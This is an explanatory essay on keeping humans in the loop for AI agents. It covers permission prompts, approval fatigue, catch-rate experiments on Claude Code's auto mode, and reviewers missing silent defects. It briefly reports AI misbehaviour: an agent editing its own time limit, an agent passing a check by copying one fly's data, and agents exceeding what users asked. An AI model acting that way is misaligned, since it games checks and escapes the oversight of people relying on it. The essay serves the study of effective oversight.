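# Keeping humans in the loop for AI agents through policy, institutions and social norms

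## Why keeping a human in the loop takes more than technical controls

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. An agent may delete a file or send a payment before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. Vendors and lawmakers mostly respond to this risk by putting a person in charge. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the software asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes that promise as an example of what oversight leaves out. Permission prompts and stop buttons are technical controls, or safeguards built into the system. To use them well,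 a person also needs knowledge, time, authority and motivation, which come largely from employers, regulators, professions and communities.

### Where a person can step in

Suppose a housing association uses an agent each month to find tenants who are late with the rent, add a late fee to their accounts and email them. A person can act at five points. Before the run, a manager can restrict the agent to reading the bank records, cap the fee and exclude tenants who have agreed a payment plan. Once the software has listed the fees, it can pause for a clerk's approval. While the agent works, the clerk can follow its log and press a stop button. Afterwards, someone can compare the fees with the bank records. Finally, a tenant whose sister paid the rent from her own account can complain to an official who can cancel the fee.

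Passi and Singh divide the work into steering before a run, real-time monitoring during it and post-hoc auditing afterwards. Their diagram of a run ends at the agent's output, so it leaves out the tenant's complaint. The tenant never chose the agent and cannot see its log. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes affected people from operators and argues that affected people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. Online platforms in the European Union already depend on such appeals. Software may make the first decision on a post, and qualified staff get involved only afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

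With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot complete an action or decision until a person approves it, so a clerk must approve each fee before it reaches an account. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for almost any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. The narrower sense is worth keeping because the two arrangements fail differently. An inattentive clerk in the loop still has to click to approve each fee, which leaves a record with their name on it, while one on the loop lets every fee through by doing nothing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) regards supervision during operation as potentially the most consequential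 kind, since a person can still act before the output takes effect.

The clerk in this example is the overseer, the person expected to notice and correct the system's errors. The developer is the company that built the agent, and the deployer is the housing association that uses it. Institutional oversight means checks on those organisations, such as a tenants' board demanding a justification before the first run, an auditor examining a year of fees, or a court awarding damages. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes part of this in its definition of human oversight, which it describes as deliberate and often distributed. In its framework, some people correct single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many outputs and redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. The clerk has one of these roles, but often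 nobody fills the others.

### Why overseers miss errors

The classic account of why overseeing automation is difficult is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial control rooms. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

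Taking over from an automated system requires skill with the controls, and that skill fades without use. A once experienced operator who has spent years watching may therefore handle a crisis like a beginner, a loss now usually called deskilling. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

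Vigilance experiments found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because they will copy figures without taking them in. More fundamentally, a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check the computer. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task" because the operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. The most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

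The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is a severe example of this pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and one of the pilots raised the nose when recovery from the stall required lowering it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. Deskilling is one proposed explanation for the crash, but the French investigators also pointed to confusing feedback from the aircraft and to poor training and communication.

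How far Bainbridge's argument applies to agents is less settled. Mitchell and colleagues think it does apply, and point to software developers who lose touch with the code they have to review, but they describe the evidence as emerging. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, raises the question of when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts stops noticing what a contract lacks, but it offers no measurements. Agents are easier to oversee than aircraft in one respect, because much of their work can wait. The housing association can leave its fees pending overnight, so nobody has to react as fast as a pilot. Monitoring is still a problem, though, and it gets worse when an agent produces more steps than a person can read.

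*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, also makes watching harder. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots acted on faulty prompts without cross-checking them, or missed problems that the system had missed. Error rates reached about 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the correct information in front of them.

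*Complacency* is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. A clerk who has seen thirty clean runs of the rent agent may open the thirty-first list between two phone calls and approve it unread. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is rational to attend to other work when a system performs well, and that people then become careless after a long spell without bad consequences. Taking the phone away might change that calculation, whereas telling the clerk to be more careful does not.

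When an overseer misses an error, the blame tends to fall on the overseer. Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Her main example besides Flight 447 is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was faulty. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* headline was "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily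 on Human Error".

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because months of inquiry preceded the publicity and technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. This implies that technical controls such as a log and a stop button make a clerk look more responsible, even if the log is unreadable and the button comes too late to help.

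### Catch rates and rare errors

Two numbers describe how well an overseer performs. The *catch rate* is the share of a system's errors or dangerous actions that the overseer detects and stops. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that the overseer stops by mistake. Both matter, because an overseer who blocks every action has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless.

In an invented case, the rent agent makes 1,000 approval requests a month, five of them dangerous. An alert clerk catches 80% of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. The developer then releases a better agent that makes one dangerous request a month. The figures are monthly averages.

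| | Dangerous requests | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, alert clerk | 5 | 80% | 5% | 1 | about 50 |
| Better agent, alert clerk | 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.2 | about 50 |
| Better agent, clerk who expects no errors | 1 | 40% | 1% | 0.6 | about 10 |

If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of stops that are justified is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the old agent, about 4 of the clerk's 54 stops are justified, or 7%. With the better agent, only about one in 63 is, or 1.6%. The clerk's colleagues complain about the other 62, and the clerk learns to let things through. In the table's last row, the agent makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the number that reach tenants each month falls only from 1 to 0.6, because a clerk who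 expects no errors stops 0.4 dangerous requests a month, half as many as the 0.8 an alert clerk would stop.

When errors are rare, it is also hard to measure what share of them a reviewer catches. If an agent makes one dangerous request a month, an employer needs 20 months to collect 20 cases, and may never discover the ones the reviewer missed. Planting faults would speed this up, but Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

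### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for effective oversight. *Causal power* means that the overseer can change what happens, which isn't possible if, for example, the stop button is broken. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and a remedy. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and follow it through, which exhaustion or a job too dull to hold a person's attention can prevent. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk. A clerk whose bonus depends on the fees collected might meet the other three conditions but not this one.

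Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. This clarifies Elish's crumple zone because, on this account, an overseer who lacks any of the three is not morally responsible for the failure, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. They caution against reading this as a legal rule.

Drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh list four requirements for human oversight: knowledge of the system's abilities and limits, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. The list divides epistemic access into general knowledge of the agent and observation of a particular run, and causal power into limits on the agent's behaviour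 and the ability to step in. These distinctions suit agents, whose users often get a pause button but no readable account of the work. But the list omits the overseer's alertness and motives. Passi and Singh treat time, training and authority separately, as duties of the deployer.

Technical design may have least to offer on self-control and fitting intentions, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective human oversight. They match the conditions with sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. The five technical factors, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, affect only the other two conditions, causal power and epistemic access. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on matters such as training, exhaustion, job design and conflicting roles. The researchers sorted the factors themselves, and they say that parts of the sorting still need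 empirical testing.

### The argument for governance

The argument assumes that agents will make errors that testing before release does not remove. Mitchell and colleagues explain that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. Sakana AI saw a small example while testing its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Better agents will fail less often, but Zhu and Cai find stronger evidence that agents have gained more ways to act than that anyone can verify their work or recover from their mistakes. The assumption is weakest for narrow agents whose actions are easy to test and undo.

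The next premise is that a person can reliably catch those errors only under conditions like the ones above. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that operators sometimes spot a system's errors, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The premise therefore implies that people catch a smaller share of errors as the conditions weaken, and a tired clerk who happens to notice a wrong fee does not refute it.

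The remaining premise is that employers, vendors, law and custom largely set the conditions for oversight. Vendors decide what the overseer can see, and Passi and Singh argue that the market rewards them more for seamless completion than for work that people can inspect. Employers decide how many lists the clerk must approve by noon. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may place a person "in the loop" while the workflow leaves that person little time. Professional custom determines which ways of working are acceptable. Even experts can lack authority. The EDPS recounts that when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Some conditions, such as conscientiousness, do depend on the individual.

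If these premises hold, oversight needs governance as well as technical controls. EDPS (2026), a checklist for organisations, likewise calls for organisational practices and training alongside technical safeguards. But a rule may not produce the conditions it names. For example, a law can make someone an overseer without ensuring they have time to do the work. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, wants evidence that people can do the job before anyone relies on them.

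One strong objection is that better interfaces would be enough. The rent agent could show the clerk six doubtful matches instead of four hundred fees, with the bank entry beside each. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that design can also influence motives, since satisfying work makes overseers more likely to have fitting intentions. But it concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. The objection would be stronger if overseers with better screens, but the same workload and incentives, caught most of the errors that matter.

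The other view is that automated checks should replace the person. Much of the case rests on Bainbridge's argument that people cannot watch for rare faults and that failures within seconds require an automatic response. A program can consistently compare every fee with the bank records, but it can test only for what somebody thought to specify. A check that looks for a payment in the tenant's own name would wrongly confirm the fee for the tenant whose sister paid.

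## Approving each action of a coding agent

The AI company Anthropic has tried both human approval and an automated check on the same dangerous commands, providing direct evidence on whether the check should replace the person. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users to approve these actions one at a time. For new sessions on most plans, a second AI model now decides whether to approve them, and Anthropic published usage data and an experiment to justify the change.

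### How a permission prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer that might rerun the test or delete a folder. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which the agent can read files freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A permission prompt then shows the proposed command, which runs only if the programmer approves it, so a human is in the loop in the strict sense.

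The programmer can approve the action once, refuse it, or tell the software to stop asking about that kind of command. An allow rule in a settings file also stops these prompts. The bypass permissions setting turns off almost every prompt, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. In plan mode, the agent writes out what it intends to do and normally cannot edit the project until the programmer approves the plan, so one approval covers the whole task.

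A programmer who can refuse an action has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The approval prompt provides less epistemic access, because it shows a command and leaves the programmer to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both problems). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a script named setup.py authorises whatever the script contains.

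### What programmers do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that many people approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless. The rejection rate is ambiguous too, because a programmer may reject a safe plan in order to build the feature another way. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more when a request is readable and comes before the work begins.

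The number of people who turn off some or all of the prompts is stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had a rule covering an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything its user can, so Anthropic regards such a rule as practically the same as allowing every command.

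*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention as a person answers one approval request after another. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

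Other answers cast doubt on that. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among everyone else (67%). It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. Programmers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved more without close review, for six of the seven action types. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing themselves, but they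 give little reason to think that warning people about the dangers would restore their attention.

In the same survey, programmers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

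People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the run, which puts the human on the loop. It also argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, since that would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

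However, the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. A command that deletes a folder can also finish before the user can interrupt it.

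### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands by paying 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They stopped the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

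The testers and the check were given the same commands, so the gap between them cannot be due to one having easier cases. The 13.6% figure is harder to apply to real work. The testers had none of their own code or customers at risk, so they had much less reason to be careful than a programmer working on their company's live database, who might catch a good deal more.

Low stakes do not explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the decline reflects a larger share of quick clickers among those who reached the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic also did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all prompts. If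 the testers did the same, refusing 5% of dangerous commands late in a session was barely better than refusing at random.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher catch rate among people who also had nothing of their own at stake. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the actions that the task required.

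The two studies set different tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, answered only 18 prompts and met an unrequested action every two or three prompts. Some of those actions were hardly dangerous, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Still, the result suggests that a lack of stakes does not necessarily push the catch rate as low as 13.6%. Short sessions, readable requests and frequent errors probably all help, but neither study varied them one at a time.

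### What a person adds to the check

Anthropic also reported that the check stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

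By itself, the check catches 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. If either the person or the check could block a command, together they would catch 943, or 89.6%. Catching those six additional commands requires a person to answer every prompt in every session.

If the errors of the testers and the check were independent, testers would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, rather than six. If each trial is treated as separate, a shortfall this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. People therefore tended to approve the commands that the check missed, perhaps because little in their wording looked dangerous.

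This is what an inattentive reviewer adds. A reviewer who stopped half of the commands the check missed would raise the total to 94.5%, so the value of keeping a person depends on how many of those commands they catch. A programmer at work knows which database is live and what they meant by an instruction, but the testers lacked such knowledge because the project was not theirs.

The check is weak on that last point. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports a test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean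 up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the code. The person who made the request could quickly correct that mistake if something alerted them to it.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses ordinary work, where actions have real consequences. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live service's database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

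These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag manual and automated sessions at different rates. For example, it might flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automated ones (both numbers are invented). Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automated ones, so automated sessions would have the higher rate instead of the lower one.

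Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have touched live systems more often, where any mistake is serious. The 6.3% is good evidence that manual approval lets serious harm through. To show that it lets through more serious harm than the check does, Anthropic would have to assign programmers to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

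### When asking more often makes oversight worse

If prompts wear people out, each unnecessary one lowers the chance that they catch the next dangerous action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out the consequences in a simulation. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

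*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of requests reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Lowering the threshold means the guard lets fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer sees more requests and misses more of the dangerous ones. Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent to find out sending what share of them to the reviewer would let the least danger through.

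| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, a reviewer who sees every action lets more dangerous ones through than a reviewer who sees about two thirds. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to data from real people. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the direction of the effect is right, but even early in a session the testers caught only about 17%, so the model's fresh reviewer is far too accurate. The best shares to review are also a poor guide to ordinary work, because Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a proportion few programmers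 would meet.

The table also implies that capacity matters more than the threshold. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, sending the best share of actions for review instead of all of them cuts the danger that gets through from 69% to 56%. Raising the capacity to 50 cuts it to 22%. A software setting can reduce the number of requests, but only an employer can provide more reviewers to share them. An employer can also give reviewers breaks, which Turan's reviewer never gets.

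### The switch to automated approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the company's check, called auto mode, as an option in March. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Companies on the Enterprise plan kept Manual as the starting mode while their administrators reviewed the change.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model, which checks them against the user's instructions and a list of forbidden categories, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. When the second model blocks an action, the agent tries another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return. The second model wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Inside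 the company, it has stopped, for example, an attempt to grant full administrative control to someone who needed only to read billing data.

This evidence supports taking people off routine prompts, but not removing them altogether. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its testers caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if reviewers get a few important requests instead of hundreds of trivial ones, an approach consistent with the fatigue model. But importance alone does not secure attention. The survey by Wu and colleagues found that programmers on safety-critical systems tend to approve more without close review. Somebody probably has to set aside time for the review and expect it to take that long.

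It also matters which requests reach the person. A reviewer who sees only the commands that the check blocks will see its false alarms and its successes, but not the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed in the experiment. To catch any of those before they run, someone has to decide in advance that certain actions need a person's approval whatever the check's result. Claude Code supports this through "ask" rules, which force a prompt even in auto mode. The other options are to review the finished work or to restrict beforehand what the agent can reach, as regulators do with automated trading. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) prefers restriction. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent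 confirmation of Anthropic's results.

### Who sets the limits and answers for the misses

Under manual approval, each programmer decides case by case what is too risky. Auto mode shifts much of that judgment to whoever writes the rules. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the check's instructions and the default list of forbidden actions. Customers can add trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions, and a company's administrators can set the starting mode or remove auto mode for everyone. Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour fewer interruptions, since customers on its business plans who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. An employer has the same incentive, but it is also harmed when an agent deletes its database.

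Leaving the rules to individual users did not work well in Yan's simulation. Another 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had no rules and were asked to approve every action. A person had approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. But people who choose "ask" still have to make the decision later, when they are busy with something else.

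When the judgment moves from the programmer to an automated check, responsibility for what gets missed moves too. Jeroen Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had switched to auto mode months before it became the default and accepted the blame for any damage that resulted. Vonk points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. In auto mode, unlike in Manual mode, no person approved the command that did the damage. Anthropic builds and updates the check but warns in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations, so the user is left to deal with whatever the check misses.

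If an employer then blamed the programmer, Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would fit better than if the programmer had clicked "approve", because the programmer never saw the command. The blame would be fairer if the programmer had turned off a safeguard or ignored a company rule about live systems. Sometimes the employer itself has chosen auto mode. Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic describes, made it the default for all 550 of its employees.

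To tell these situations apart after an accident, an investigator needs a record of what the agent did and which rule or person allowed each action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of programmers said they log or audit their agents' actions.

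## Checking an agent's finished work

Instead of approving each action, a person can let the agent finish and then review its work. This suits work that does no harm until somebody relies on it, such as unreleased code or an unpublished analysis. The reviewer doesn't have to respond to prompts while the agent works and can choose when to do the review. But incorrect work often looks finished, and even a diligent reviewer can miss a mistake if they don't know what would expose it.

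### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to each build six small functions with a coding agent, for jobs such as billing members and keeping class rosters. The researchers controlled the agent's code so that it was correct in two of each person's six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automated tests that everyone had to run. In the remaining two it failed those tests, and a comment explained why. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

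In the billing task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total but silently ignored them. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success, so a manager would learn very little by asking "are you sure?" Asking how thoroughly someone had checked was a bit more useful. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but not the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed, and only one said the reverse.

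Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the difference is the time spent repairing the code after finding the fault. More time did not guarantee success. The billing task was the quickest of the six, at about six minutes, and nine of 12 people fixed its defect. A task about overlapping class times took nearly nine minutes, and only one of 12 people noticed that the code merged classes that ran back to back. An employer who only required ten minutes per review might therefore get slower reviews that miss the same defects.

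Programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that checking a machine draws on the skill of doing the job by hand, and suggests that people don't pick up that skill by delegating more.

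### Where the checking stopped

The researchers also traced how far each attempt got, using the participants' messages, test runs and edits.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

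Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not recognize what it meant.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, though participants were no more likely to go beyond the required tests. Their checks were better targeted, and they understood the results more often. Between the two rounds, they saw which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one person said this made them suspect a trap. Employers could give similar feedback by auditing a sample of reviews and telling reviewers what they missed. Practice with the interface may also explain some of the improvement.

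Participants wore smart glasses and a watch, but neither their eye movements nor their heart rate reliably showed who was overseeing the agent well. Those who fixed a defect spent more of the task not typing than those who didn't (62% of the time, against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that scored reviewers by activity could rate careful reviewers as idle.

The 39% figure may not apply to ordinary work. Two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than a good agent would. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks "felt low stakes", and programmers who know their own software may know better where it could break. The average also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since the success rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks.

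### After a visible failure

The researchers varied the order of the tasks to see whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Overall it did not, as participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after. How soon the defect followed the failure seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly revived people's scrutiny and that a single success was enough for it to fade.

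The 11 tasks came from only six people, so a couple of weak programmers or one hard task could account for much of the gap. In a test that allowed for each person contributing more than one task, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was 4.6%, just under the conventional 5% limit. If those six people had fixed one more defect, a simple comparison of the counts would no longer have met that limit. The difference persisted after adjusting for task difficulty, but the researchers call the result only suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, an employer who plants faults to keep reviewers alert would have to plant them very often.

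### One fly for the group

These programmers had a written list of requirements, but in the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the scientists often knew the standard for good work without having written it down. The team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary laboratory tasks, lets them run, and examines the outputs and logs.

One task used videos of fruit flies under a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The scientists expected it to calculate each fly's average speed in both conditions and then average across the flies. Instead, the agent picked one fly with plenty of data and used it to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin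 and the agent passed.

Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3. An agent that copies one fly's data five times would also report 3 if it copied the third fly, but 5 if it copied the fifth. The copying also makes all five flies look identical, so a result based on one animal appears far more certain than it is.

The team noticed the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Requiring every analysis to include a table with one row per fly would probably have exposed the copying sooner, since five identical rows look odd, but somebody still has to know that the rows should differ. The result was an error because it broke the laboratory's norm, "compute per fly, then average", which exists because a claim about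 flies in general depends on how much individual flies vary. Someone who only wanted the group's average speed and didn't know the norm would have had no reason to object to the number.

### Labels one frame out

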